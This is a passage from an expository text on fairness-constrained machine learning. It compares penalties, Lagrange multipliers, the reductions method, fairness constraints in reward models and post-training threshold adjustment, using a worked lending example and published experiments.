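This comes to 59 at a gap of 30 points, 62 at zero, and a maximum of 63 at 10 points. Because the gap is squared, each one-point reduction lowers the penalty by less as the gap shrinks. Going from 30 points to 29 lowers it by 0.59, and going from 11 to 10 lowers it by 0.21. Going from 10 to 9 lowers it by only 0.19, which is less than the 0.2 it costs, so the lender stops at 10. In general, the best gap is 0.1/w, up to the original 30 points. Doubling the weight to 0.02 gives 5 points, and no finite weight gives exactly zero.

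Another option is to penalize only the part of the gap above a tolerance. If the lender's tolerance is 10 points, any weight above 0.2 produces a 10-point gap. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) applies such a penalty to the equal opportunity gap in simulated lending, with a tolerance of 2.5 points. As the weight rose from 1 to 10, the gap fell from 30 points to 2. Weights of 5 and above kept the gap within the tolerance, while a weight of 4 left it slightly above but earned more.

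The choice of the penalty's shape is a value judgement. A flat rate penalizes the thirtieth point of gap as much as the first. Squaring the gap penalizes large gaps disproportionately and small ones very little, and an allowance exempts the first ten points. Two lenders who care equally about fairness could end up with different rules because one of them squared the gap.

### How designers build penalties

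Penalties, like constraints, need a smooth stand-in for the gap in yes-or-no decisions.

Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, penalise the mutual information between the prediction and the group, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other:

Σ P(y, g) ln [P(y, g) / (P(y) P(g))]

The sum runs over every combination of prediction y and group g. Mutual information is zero when prediction and group are independent, which is demographic parity. It is calculated from the model's predicted probabilities, so it changes smoothly during training. If it were calculated from the lender's approvals, it would be 0.051 at the 30-point gap and 0.0051 at a 10-point gap, with 60 approvals in A and 50 in B. Cutting the gap to a third cuts the penalty to a tenth, so the penalty is roughly proportional to the square of the gap.

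The penalty was tested on 16,281 records from the Adult census data. The task was to predict high income, and the gap was measured between men and women. The last column of the table below shows the accuracy lost per point of gap closed, compared with the row above.

| Weight | Accuracy | Gap in points | Accuracy lost per point closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 18.9 | |
| 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 | 0.2 points |
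| 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 | 0.4 points |
| 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 | 0.8 points |

Here, unlike in the lending example, accuracy falls faster as the gap shrinks, so different weights produce different gaps. The model in the bottom row is weak, though. Roughly 24% of the people in the data have high incomes, so predicting a low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate with no gap. A competing method, which adjusts a simpler model until its gap is close to zero, reached 81.3% accuracy with a gap of 0.2 points, better on both measures than a weight of 15. Kamishima and colleagues also found that large weights create many local minima, where training can get stuck.

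Google's MinDiff penalises differences between the groups' whole score distributions. *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching* (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019) measures the difference with maximum mean discrepancy. This statistic uses a similarity function that is 1 for two identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart. It is the average similarity within one group, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between the two.

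The lender's three bands are so far apart that, at the researchers' setting, scores in different bands have almost zero similarity. The average similarity is then 0.38 within each group and 0.29 across groups, which gives a discrepancy of 0.18. Moving B's 20 strongest applicants further above the threshold was enough to satisfy the covariance constraint, but it would raise the discrepancy to 0.38, so training with MinDiff would not encourage it.

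Prost and his co-authors compare scores only among people whose true outcome is negative, which targets the gap in false positive rates. A designer who wants demographic parity compares everyone's scores, and one who wants equal opportunity compares only the scores of people with the good outcome (*Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, 2025). With more than two groups, the designer compares each group's scores with the overall distribution.

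On Adult, an earlier penalty based on correlation reduced the false positive gap from 14 points to 2 as its weight rose, but accuracy fell from 85% to 65%, which is worse than predicting a low income for everyone. MinDiff with the new statistic reduced the gap to below 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%. Prost and colleagues also tried both penalties on two production systems. In one that classifies items as undesirable, the false positive rate for the protected group was 5.2 times the majority's under the correlation penalty and 2.8 times under the new one. In a recommender system, the correlation penalty reduced the gap in ranking accuracy by 60%, and the new one cut the remaining gap by 65%. Overall performance barely changed in either system.

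Adversarial training uses a second model instead of a formula to compute the penalty. The second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and the first model's objective includes a weighted penalty when those predictions are accurate. If even the best possible predictor does no better than chance, the output contains no information about the group. Training is difficult because both models keep changing in response to each other, and Prost and his co-authors mention instability as a drawback.

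### Steering a model to a chosen trade-off

With all these methods, the designer learns how large the gap is only after picking a weight and training a model. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025) notes that tuning the weight objectively is often impossible, and instead trains models at 20 weights from 0 to 0.95 and compares the results. This works if the results change gradually as the weight rises, but they may not. In the small-business loan experiment described earlier, Troxell and colleagues found that small increases in the weight often produced a model that predicted default for everyone or for no one. Squaring the penalty did not help, so the straight frontier that causes the lender's jump cannot fully explain this result. The gap also often differed widely between the validation and test data.

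When the very tight limits in the image experiments were loosened tenfold, the penalised networks' accuracy on the smiling task rose to 65% and 71% for two of the five designs but stayed near 50% for the others. The fairness layer scored between 82% and 91%.

*Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces CPT, a method that lets the user request a trade-off by giving a target ratio of fairness loss to classification loss. A ratio of 2:1 favours accuracy, because it lets the fairness loss stay twice as large as the classification loss, and 1:3 favours fairness.

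When the ratio of the two losses is far from the target, CPT reduces only the loss that is too high relative to the other. When the ratio is close, it looks for a change to the model that improves both losses, or at least worsens neither, while keeping the ratio near the target. Each training step uses only a small batch of examples, which may include nobody from some groups. CPT therefore averages the direction of improvement over recent batches, and it ignores the model's least influential parameters when comparing directions.

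The table shows test results for detecting toxic comments, with a plain weighted sum for comparison. The gap is the sum of the differences in true and false positive rates across racial groups.

| Requested ratio | Weighted sum: accuracy, gap | CPT: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 74.8%, 7.4 | 73.2%, 7.9 |
| 1:1 | 74.4%, 5.9 | 72.1%, 3.5 |
| 1:2 | 74.1%, 5.1 | 70.8%, 2.6 |
| 1:3 | 50.8%, 0.1 | 69.8%, 2.6 |

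The weighted sum's results barely change until the last row, where the model is close to guessing. CPT's results change in steps, without that collapse. CPT gives better control, but not always better models. In the first row, the weighted sum has both higher accuracy and a smaller gap. On a second task, predicting medical occupations from biographies, the weighted sum reached 90.6% accuracy with a gap of 7.4, while CPT reached 83.4% with a gap of 7.5. CPT could reduce the gap further on that task, to 4.3 at 75.8% accuracy, and none of the six weighted sums reached a gap that small.

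Du and colleagues acknowledge that CPT also needs tedious tuning. For example, averaging the fairness direction over a longer period shifts the result towards fairness, so the length of that period works as another weight. The user also requests a ratio of losses and still has to measure the gap in points afterwards.

### The case for weights

In *Learning to Be Fair* (2021), Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues argue for weights on principle. Their example is a hypothetical programme that pays for a public defender's clients to ride to court. Some clients miss court dates because they cannot get there, and they can face arrest and jail as a result. The researchers used 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, and assumed that a ride costs $5 a mile and guarantees attendance.

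The most efficient policy gives rides to the clients whose chance of attending court rises most per dollar. This policy favours people who live near the courthouse, and the county's Vietnamese residents tend to live further away. With a budget of about $80,000, it would spend an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client.

A policymaker who dislikes this difference can put a price on it. The utility of a policy is

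average benefit − Σ λ_g × |average spending on group g − average spending on everyone|

and the policymaker maximises it without exceeding the budget. The benefit can include more than attendance, such as extra value for clients whom the police stop often. Each group g has its own weight λ_g. For the lender, with approval rates in place of spending and the same weight for both groups, the penalty is the familiar one, because the two groups' distances from the overall rate add up to the 30-point gap.

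Chohlas-Wood and colleagues turn this into a linear program. An absolute value is not linear, so they introduce an extra variable for each group and require the spending difference to lie between minus that variable and plus it. Because a larger variable lowers the utility, the solver shrinks it until it equals the absolute difference. With 1,000 types of client, ten groups and five possible actions, ordinary software took one or two seconds. A squared penalty is harder to compute, and for arbitrary utility functions they prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. The flat-rate penalty is therefore more convenient to compute, though it has the same shape that makes the lender's gap jump.

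They also simulated a programme that learns which clients benefit while it is running, with an average budget of $5 per client. Without a penalty, three learning algorithms spent between $2.19 and $3.36 less than that average on each Vietnamese client. With a weight of 0.004, which the researchers call a mild preference, the shortfall was $1.21 to $2.21, more than half of what it was without the penalty. At that weight, a one-dollar deviation in a group's average spending counts as much as four missed appearances per 1,000 clients.

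They surveyed 136 Americans, sampled to match the population by sex, age and ethnicity. Respondents read about a city with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where the Black residents live further from the courthouse on average. They then chose how to divide the rides, using a chart of how many people would make it to court under each option. The vast majority accepted fewer court appearances overall to give Black clients more rides. Their preferred divisions varied widely, including among Democrats and among Republicans.

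The argument for weights can be set out in four premises:

1. What matters about a decision rule is what happens to people under it.
2. Policymakers and the public care about both the total benefit and its division between groups, and would trade some of one for the other.
3. A utility function with suitable weights can express that trade.
4. A fixed rule such as exact parity matches the preferred trade only by luck, because it takes no account of what parity costs in the case at hand.

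If all four hold, a designer should find out what people prefer, choose weights to match and maximise the resulting utility.

### Objections to the premises

The survey supports the second premise better than the fourth. Individual answers varied, but the average respondent in both parties gave about half the rides to Black clients, which is exact parity. A city that had to choose one policy and used the average answer would adopt the rule that the argument is meant to oppose. Some respondents also wanted to give Black clients more than half the rides. A penalty on the gap cannot represent that preference, because it penalizes departures from parity in either direction. Chohlas-Wood and his co-authors point out that a policymaker could set a different target for each group, which would solve this problem.

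Many people reject the first premise because they hold that some ways of treating people are wrong however good the results, a view that philosophers call deontological. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, describe such views as constraints on the actions a person may choose from, and add that their defenders struggle to justify the particular constraints they pick. A lender, for example, would find it hard to explain why a gap of 10 points is acceptable and 11 is not. But a penalty on the gap also leaves out some consequences. Card and Smith criticise the standard fairness criteria for counting only immediate effects on the people being judged. The lender's gap treats a loan that transforms a borrower's life the same as one that ruins it, because each is one approval.

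Someone also has to set the weight. Chohlas-Wood and his co-authors propose showing policymakers pairs of realistic outcomes and inferring the weight from their choices. In machine learning practice, the engineer often chooses it. *Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* calls the weight "fully exogenous" and leaves it to the modeller, guided by ethical standards or regulation. *Penalized Fair Regression for Multiple Groups in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) searches automatically for a separate weight for each group, but ranks the candidates by a score that combines accuracy and fairness using another weight, which the user has to supply. The toolkit AIF360 includes the mutual information penalty with a default weight of 1, although in the penalty's original experiment a weight of 5 still left three quarters of the gap.

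This objection also applies to hard constraints, since somebody has to choose their tolerance. But outsiders can check a constraint more easily than a weight. A regulator can compare a 10-point limit with the lender's approval rates. Weights of 0.19 and 0.21 look almost identical, and only someone who knows the lender's whole frontier could tell that one closes the gap and the other leaves it unchanged.

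Even a perfect survey might not settle what is fair. If most respondents had cared only about total appearances, demographic parity would have received a weight of zero, and Vietnamese clients in Santa Clara would have had no grounds for complaint under this approach. Defenders can reply that someone has to choose the weight, and that a broad survey is better than an engineer's guess. Card and Smith regard any choice of values as political. They recommend seeking out a wide range of views to learn how people disagree, rather than to supply numbers for a calculation. Chohlas-Wood et al. concede that some people may be unwilling to say how much they would give up for demographic parity at all.

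The third premise is that all the harms share one scale. The lender gets the profit while applicants bear the harm of a gap, and the weight converts one into the other. Card and Smith doubt that anyone can measure well-being accurately enough to compare it between people, and they note that a single total can hide very different distributions. The parity term partly addresses the problem of distribution by including it in the objective, but it does not address the problem of measurement. Someone who thinks fairness should always come before profit will also reject any such conversion.

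Chohlas-Wood and his co-authors treat the budget as a hard constraint rather than weighing it against other goals, so no number of extra court appearances can justify exceeding it. They also note that the law may forbid policymakers to use race or ethnicity when allocating rides, in which case policymakers would have to use geography or income instead.

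## Lagrange multipliers: weights that adjust until a constraint is met

A lender who wants a gap of at most 10 points can impose that limit directly, or try one weight after another until the result comes close. A Lagrange multiplier connects the two approaches. It is a weight on the gap, but the lender chooses only the limit, and an algorithm finds the weight that meets it.

### The Lagrangian

For the problem of maximising V(d) subject to gap(d) ≤ δ, the Lagrangian is

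L(d, λ) = V(d) − λ × (gap(d) − δ), with λ ≥ 0

This looks like the weighted objective, except that it measures the gap from the tolerance and leaves the multiplier λ open.

The constrained problem can be described as a game in which the lender picks a rule and an opponent, who has seen it, picks λ to make L as small as possible. With a tolerance of 10 points, the original rule, whose gap is 30, gives L = 68 − 20λ, and the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the lender closes the gap completely, L is 62 + 10λ, so the opponent sets λ to zero and L is 62. At a gap of exactly 10 points, λ makes no difference and L is 64. A lender who foresees this will avoid every rule that breaks the limit and choose the best of the others, which solves the original constrained problem. Research papers usually minimise a loss instead of maximising a value, so they call this a min-max problem,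 with the minimum taken over models and the maximum over multipliers.

In the dual problem the opponent moves first. The opponent announces λ, and the lender replies with the best rule at that weight.

| λ | Gap of the lender's best rule | L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 points | 68 |
| 0.1 | 30 points | 66 |
| 0.2 | anything from 0 to 30 | 64 |
| 0.3 | 0 points | 65 |
| 0.4 | 0 points | 66 |

The opponent does best with 0.2, which limits the lender to 64, the same value as in the constrained problem. In general, the lender can do better in the dual than in the constrained problem, but never worse. The difference is called the duality gap, and it is unrelated to the gap between groups.

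### The multiplier as a price

At the solution, the multiplier is the constraint's shadow price, which is the performance gained by loosening the limit by one unit. If the lender's tolerance rises from 10 points to 11, one more person from A's middle band gets a loan and the value rises from 64 to 64.2. The multiplier is 0.2 per point at any tolerance under 30, because the lender's frontier is a straight line. Above 30 it is zero, because the original rule already meets the limit.

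Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, give the general result that the multiplier equals the rate at which the best achievable loss falls as the limit loosens, if the duality gap is zero and that loss changes smoothly with the limit. For most real models this is only approximately true.

On real data, each further reduction in the gap usually reduces accuracy by more than the last, as it did in the census experiment by Kamishima and his co-authors. Training with multipliers also measures this tradeoff for each constraint. Barthakur and Chamon trained an image classifier under 100 constraints, one for each class of image, that required a loss of zero on the training images. The final multipliers had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's error rates on new images, so the largest multipliers mostly belonged to the classes with the most errors. A lender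 with many groups might use multipliers in the same way to find the groups for which its model is least accurate.

### When a fixed weight gives the same answer

Fixing the weight at 0.2, the value of the multiplier, would not let the lender drop the limit. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) sets out when a fixed weight works. If the loss and the constraint are both convex, and the weight equals the multiplier at the solution, then the constrained solution also minimises the weighted sum. If the loss is strictly convex (curved everywhere, with no flat or straight stretches), it is the only minimiser. The lender's problem is convex but made of straight lines, so a weight of 0.2 leaves every gap from 0 to 30 tied.

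The designer also has to know the right weight, which normally means having solved the constrained problem already.

Without convexity there may be no right weight. Ramirez and his co-authors show this with a problem in one variable, adapted from a blog post by Jonas Degrave and Ira Korshunova: minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2. Take ε = 0.5. Since cos x falls as x grows, the best choice is the largest x that meets the limit. That is π/6, where cos x is 0.866, and the multiplier there is 0.577. A fixed weight c turns the problem into minimising cos x + c sin x, with these results:

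| Weight c | At x = 0 | At x = π/6 | At x = π/2 | Minimum at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.116 | 0.5 | π/2, which breaks the limit |
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.155 | 0.577 | π/2, which breaks the limit |
| 1 | 1 | 1.366 | 1 | both ends |
| 2 | 1 | 1.866 | 2 | 0, with sin x far below the limit |

Every weight leads to one end of the range or the other. At the supposedly correct weight, 0.577, the constrained solution is the worst point in the range.

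This is because the pair (cos x, sin x) traces a quarter circle as x varies, and the curve bulges away from the origin, where both quantities would be zero. Minimising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line towards the origin until it last touches the curve, which on this curve happens only at an end. In general, fixed weights can reach a point on a frontier only if no straight line between two other points on the frontier passes through a better point, while a hard constraint can also reach the remaining points.

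Choosing between x = 0 and x = π/2 with equal probability does better still. The average of sin x is then 0.5, which meets the limit, and the average of cos x is also 0.5, well below 0.866. The optimal value of the dual problem is 0.5 too, so randomizing closes the duality gap of 0.366, although the limit now holds only on average.

### How far the counterexample applies to large models

Barthakur and Chamon's theory suggests that dents of this kind matter less as models become more flexible. A model that can draw fine distinctions among applicants can apply one rule to some and a different rule to the rest, which gives the same average results as choosing between the rules at random. They prove that if the model could be any function, and no single combination of features had a positive probability, the duality gap would be zero even with a non-convex loss. For a real model, the error depends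 on how closely it can approximate such a function, how much data there is, how smooth the model and losses are, and how large the multipliers are. A more flexible model reduces the approximation error but needs more data to control another part of the error.

So the cosine example proves what can happen, but it is weaker evidence about large neural networks. Even so, the theory does not fully justify fixed weights, because it concerns the best model that exists, which ordinary training may not find, and it does not resolve ties like the lender's.

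Earlier results of this kind covered only inequalities. Exact demographic parity is an equality, and Barthakur and Chamon needed stronger assumptions to handle it. The problem must stay solvable when the target moves slightly in either direction, and the smoothness of the model affects the error. The multiplier on an equality can be negative, since the correction may have to favour either group.

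They tested the equality on COMPAS, the reoffending dataset, with ten random splits and a smooth stand-in for the yes-or-no decisions. Exact parity gave the smallest differences between groups, a tolerance of 0.01 points gave about the same, and a tolerance of 1 point gave noticeably larger ones. They also tried prescribing the rate of favourable decisions for every group. A target of 50% matched ordinary demographic parity in accuracy, while targets of 10% and 90% produced models that treated almost everyone alike. A prescribed rate would let the lender avoid levelling down. Approving 60 people in each group is worth 60, compared with 62 for approving 50 in each, and ten people in B gain a loan.

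### The training loop

For a model with thousands or billions of settings, nobody can calculate the multiplier in advance. The usual method finds it during training, starting from λ = 0 and repeating three steps:

1. Update the model to reduce the loss plus λ times the gap.
2. Measure the gap.
3. Replace λ with λ + η × (gap − δ), or with zero if that is negative.

The multiplier rises while the model violates the constraint and falls when there is slack. The step size η controls how fast it moves. With η = 0 the multiplier never changes, so training with a fixed weight is a special case of this loop.

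Suppose the lender runs the loop with a tolerance of 10 points and η = 0.006, and in each round finds the best rule for the current multiplier.

| Round | Multiplier | Gap | Value | Change in multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 30 | 68 | +0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 30 | 68 | +0.12 |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0 | 62 | −0.06 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 30 | 68 | +0.12 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0 | 62 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0 | 62 | −0.06 |
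| 7 | 0.18 | 30 | 68 | +0.12 |

Rounds 4 to 6 then repeat forever. The multiplier oscillates around 0.2 and the gap swings between 30 points and zero, so no single round produces the 10-point gap the lender asked for. Averaged over a cycle, however, the gap is 10 points and the value is 64, which is the constrained optimum.

### Damping the oscillation

One fix is to add a squared penalty on the violation to the Lagrangian, which gives the augmented Lagrangian. The squared term makes intermediate gaps worth choosing, and the multiplier then moves the chosen gap to the tolerance. If the lender adds 0.005 × (gap − 10)² and keeps the same step size, the gap is 30, 18, 13.2 and 11.3 points in the first four rounds and settles at 10, while the multiplier rises smoothly to 0.2.

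Another fix uses a PI controller, a tool from engineering. The plain loop sets the multiplier from the running total of past violations. A PI controller adds a term for the current violation, so the multiplier responds before the total has built up and falls sooner. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien have shown elsewhere that the two fixes are equivalent.

In the cosine problem, the plain loop either oscillates or gets stuck at an end of the range. With enough damping, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer at every limit they tested. They acknowledge that having to choose the amount of damping as well discourages people from using such methods. Training on small batches also makes the multiplier noisy, because each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gap. But a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful warning that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy.

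### A game between classifiers and weights

The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues allows the oscillation and uses the average. They describe training as a game in which one player chooses a classifier to minimize the Lagrangian and the other chooses the multipliers to maximize it. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing their choice, and the first player's strategy solves the constrained problem.

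In each round, the algorithm converts the multipliers into a cost for every possible decision about every person in the training data. It then passes those costs to an ordinary learning algorithm, which needs to know nothing about fairness. With two equally large groups and demographic parity, a multiplier of t adds t to the cost of approving anyone in A and takes t off the cost of approving anyone in B. This is the same as training on the original outcomes with new weights on the examples:

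| Past borrower | Weight in training | At t = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|
| A, repaid | 1 − t | 0.76 |
| A, defaulted | 1 + t | 1.24 |
| B, repaid | 1 + t | 1.24 |
| B, defaulted | 1 − t | 0.76 |

In A's middle band, 18 of every 30 borrowers repaid. At t = 0.24, the repayers have a total weight of 13.7 and the defaulters 14.9, so the learner denies the band. At t = 0.12, the totals are 15.8 and 13.4, so the learner approves it. The decision flips at t = 0.2, which is the shadow price.

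After each round, the algorithm measures how far the new classifier violates each constraint and shifts weight towards the constraints with the largest accumulated violations. It stops when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount by switching from its average strategy so far.

The result is a randomised classifier, which decides each new case by drawing one of the classifiers from the training rounds and using its decision. In the lender's cycle, one classifier in three approves A's middle band, so each person in that band has a one-in-three chance of a loan. They would have the same chance if the lender chose 10 of the 30 by lot, which was the best rule under the 10-point constraint.

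Agarwal and his co-authors prove that if the learner finds the best classifier in every round, the mixture's error is close to the lowest the constraints allow, up to sampling error. The algorithm caps the total size of the multipliers at B. Apart from sampling error, the violation can exceed the tolerance by slightly more than 1/B, so a cap of 10 guarantees only that the excess is at most about 10 percentage points, and a cap of 100 limits it to about one. The maximum number of rounds needed grows with the square of B, but only slowly with the number of constraints.

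The experiments compared the method with adjusting decisions after training, reweighting the data once and relabelling borderline examples. They used four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, a survey of US law students and a Dutch census. The method matched or beat all three alternatives. On every dataset except the Dutch census, almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy.

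Many organisations would find it hard to defend a lottery between two identical applicants. Agarwal and colleagues therefore offer a simpler version that tries a grid of multipliers and keeps the single classifier with the best trade-off. It did almost as well on new data, although it sometimes failed to reach the smallest disparities on the training data. For demographic parity with two groups, the grid has one dimension. With four groups it has three, or six for equalized odds, and the search takes too much computation. Narasimhan, Cotter and colleagues report in *Approximate Heavily-Constrained Learning with Lagrange Multiplier Models* that keeping the model from the last round often works well, but not always. It would never work for the undamped lender, because the last model has a gap of either 30 points or none.

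Narasimhan and his co-authors also deal with very long lists of constraints. A designer who wants fairness for every combination of race, sex and age band may face hundreds of groups, some with few members. The researchers train a second model to predict each multiplier from a description of its constraint, instead of adjusting each multiplier separately. If that model is too simple, some constraints will not be met. In the simplest case, where a set of constraints shares one multiplier, the method enforces them only on average.

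### Constraints that have no gradient

For yes-or-no decisions, the actual gap between groups has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth surrogate instead. A model can satisfy the constraint on the surrogate without closing the actual gap.

In 2019 Andrew Cotter and his co-authors proposed using both the surrogate and the real gap, in a method called the proxy-Lagrangian. The model trains against the surrogate, which has a usable slope, while the multiplier responds to the real gap, which has to be measured but needs no slope. Narasimhan and colleagues call this a non-zero-sum game, because its two players, the model and the multiplier, no longer score the outcome by the same formula. If the lender's model met the surrogate constraint by raising the scores of people it already approved, the real gap would still be 30 points and the multiplier would keep rising. But the multiplier affects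 the model only through the surrogate, so raising it helps only if the added weight on the surrogate eventually changes some decisions.

### Evidence on tuning

Ramirez and his co-authors compared fixed weights with multipliers on an artificial task. A linear classifier had to separate 400 points, half in each class, while keeping its average predicted probability for class 0 at 70% or more. They tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, as fixed weights and as step sizes for the multiplier.

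None of the 20 fixed weights brought the average within a percentage point of the 70% target. The 14 smallest left it between 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. With a multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes reached the target, and the five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to it.

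This is good evidence that a step size is easier to choose than a weight, but it doesn't show that weights can't work, since the researchers grant that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable one. The two accuracy figures also belong to different solutions, at 70% and 75%, and a stricter requirement would lower accuracy under any method. The task had no groups, and the figures come from the training data.

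In a second experiment, a neural network for recognising handwritten digits had to work with at most half of its connections active. Searching for a suitable weight took seven full training runs. A multiplier can reach such a target in one run, and it made each run only 1.6% slower. Any loss of accuracy from a poorly chosen weight was hard to see, though, because training accuracy was at least 99.96% in all seven runs.

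Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, ran a test with real groups, which the ICLR conference published in 2026. They trained networks on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. In Virginia they used five groups based on marital status and required each group's average loss to stay within 0.05 of the average across groups. The results on validation data were:

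| Method | Setting | Loss | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty | weight 0 | 0.432 | 0.075 |
| Penalty | weight 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.030 |
| Penalty | weight 0.4 | 0.512 | 0.001 |
| Penalty | weight 0.5 | 0.550 | 0.000 |
| Damped multipliers | four pairs of step sizes | 0.530 to 0.542 | 0.000 |

The researchers judged the tuned penalty comparable to the constrained methods. At a weight of 0.4, its loss was slightly lower than the multiplier method's, with almost no violation. On the test data, however, it broke the limit for divorced people, while the constrained methods stayed within bounds. The penalty was also sensitive to its weight, since a change of 0.1 either brought back a clear violation or raised the loss by 0.038. By contrast, changing the multiplier method's step sizes fivefold moved its loss by at most 0.012.

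Two other constrained algorithms in the benchmark, which do not use multipliers in this way, were less stable. Their results varied widely with their settings, and for one of them the loss ranged from 0.51 to 0.62. Kliachkin and colleagues also point out that no existing algorithm is guaranteed to converge on problems as irregular as these.

A second test, on data from Oklahoma, suggests that a constraint on losses may do little to make decisions more equal. The constraint required the model's average loss to be almost the same for white and non-white residents. On new data, the multiplier method reduced the gap between the two groups' rates of favourable predictions only from about 20 percentage points to 17, and accuracy fell from 79% to 78%.

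### Fairness constraints in reward models

Developers of language models often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to steer the language model. If the reward model matches the preferences of some groups better than others, the language model can end up favoring those groups' preferences too.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) adds multipliers to this stage. Its method, FARO, limits how much groups can differ in the probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. The demographic parity version compares whole groups, the equalized odds version compares groups among cases with the same outcome, and a third version compares groups among people who share an attribute that may legitimately matter, such as age when the model is giving educational advice.

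FARO trains the reward model until its loss nearly stops falling, updates the multipliers and repeats. To keep the number of constraints manageable, it compares every group with one reference group. Two other groups can then differ by up to the sum of their tolerances, so a designer who wants a 10-point limit between any two groups has to set each group's tolerance to 5 points.

Choi and her co-authors trained reward models on PRISM, a set of human preferences with demographic information. They then used them to choose answers on BBQ, a test of social bias that includes questions without enough information to answer. The bias scores on those questions were:

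| Language model | Original | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2b | 14.7 | 6.8 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 11.9 | 9.2 | 10.9 | 9.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 9.1 | 10.9 | 8.0 |

Compared with the original language models, bias fell in every case and accuracy mostly stayed within two points. But without a comparison to a reward model trained on the same data with no constraint, or with a tuned penalty, we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the multipliers.

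Choi and colleagues also prove that a fairer reward model produces a language model at least as fair as the one an ordinary reward model would produce, up to a small error. Their guarantee for the reward model applies to a model whose parameters are averaged over all the rounds, whereas Agarwal and his co-authors averaged decisions. In a neural network, these two kinds of averaging can give very different results, so the guarantee's practical value depends on whether the averaged network behaves like the networks that went into it.

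### Do penalties weaken accountability?

Ramirez and his co-authors also object to fixed weights for a reason that would hold even if tuning took no effort. A constraint sets an explicit level, so anyone can check whether the model meets it, and raising the level visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. In their example, a classifier is supposed to have no fairness gap, but its developers accept a small gap in return for accuracy and report only the accuracy.

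They argue for this claim but do not test it. The lender's jump at 0.2 supports it, since an engineer could restore the full 30-point gap with a tiny change to the weight. Under a constraint, the engineer would have to raise the tolerance to 30 points, a change any reviewer would understand at once.

A constraint can also go unmet without anyone noticing. In the 70% experiment, the five smallest step sizes left the average probability between 50% and 60%, although the written problem still required 70%. A developer could weaken a fairness limit in the same way, or by choosing a low cap on the multipliers or a surrogate that is easier to satisfy, and call that tuning as well. But if the limit is stated, anyone who measures the result can see the failure. A developer who uses a penalty can also state a limit. For example, the targets in Meta's housing-ad settlement bind the company whichever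 objective its engineers use in training. Accountability therefore depends mainly on publishing a level and checking it, though a constrained formulation makes it harder to avoid choosing a level.

Ramirez and his co-authors list five counterarguments to their own position. Three are practical: penalties fit into ordinary training software, they often work well enough, and constrained problems can be hard to solve. The Virginia results support the claim that penalties work well enough when someone has time to tune the weight. Ramirez's group replies that an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement, and that a penalty only moves the difficulty into choosing the weight. They also concede that a model may meet a constraint in training and break it on new data, but point out that penalties offer no better protection.

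The remaining counterargument they consider is that a penalty may describe the problem better. If fairness is one preference among several, or if no particular threshold is meaningful, a hard limit imposes a sharper cutoff than the situation warrants. They accept this and limit their case to non-negotiable requirements. Their argument cannot settle whether a particular fairness criterion is non-negotiable. Chohlas-Wood and his co-authors would cite their survey to argue that it usually is not.

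## Adjusting decisions after training

A lender that cannot retrain its model can still choose whom to approve at each score. Hardt and colleagues worked out the best way to make that choice under equal opportunity or equalized odds, using only the score, group and outcome of each past applicant.

### A point that both groups can reach

For each group, the lender first plots a point for every threshold, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The line through these points is the group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. With three score bands, each curve has only four points.

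| Who gets a loan | A: false positive rate, true positive rate | B: false positive rate, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Top band | 16.1%, 65.2% | 4.1%, 35.3% |
| Top two bands | 54.8%, 91.3% | 28.6%, 70.6% |
| Everybody | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

The lender can reach any point on the straight line between two marks by randomly assigning each applicant to one of the two thresholds. It can also reach any point between the curve and the diagonal line on which approvals are no better than random. Equal opportunity requires both groups to be at the same height on the plot, and equalized odds requires them to be at the same point.

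The original rule approves 91.3% of repayers in A and 70.6% in B. Lowering A's rate by one point means refusing 0.69 repayers and 0.46 defaulters from the middle band, which reduces the lender's value by 0.23. Raising B's rate by one point means lending to 0.51 more repayers and 1.19 more defaulters from the bottom band, which reduces it by 0.68. The lender therefore does best to equalize the rates by lowering A's to 70.6%. Everyone in A's top band still gets a loan, and each person in its middle band has about a one-in-five chance. The overall approval rates are then 56.2% in A and 50% in B, and the value falls from 68 to 63.2.

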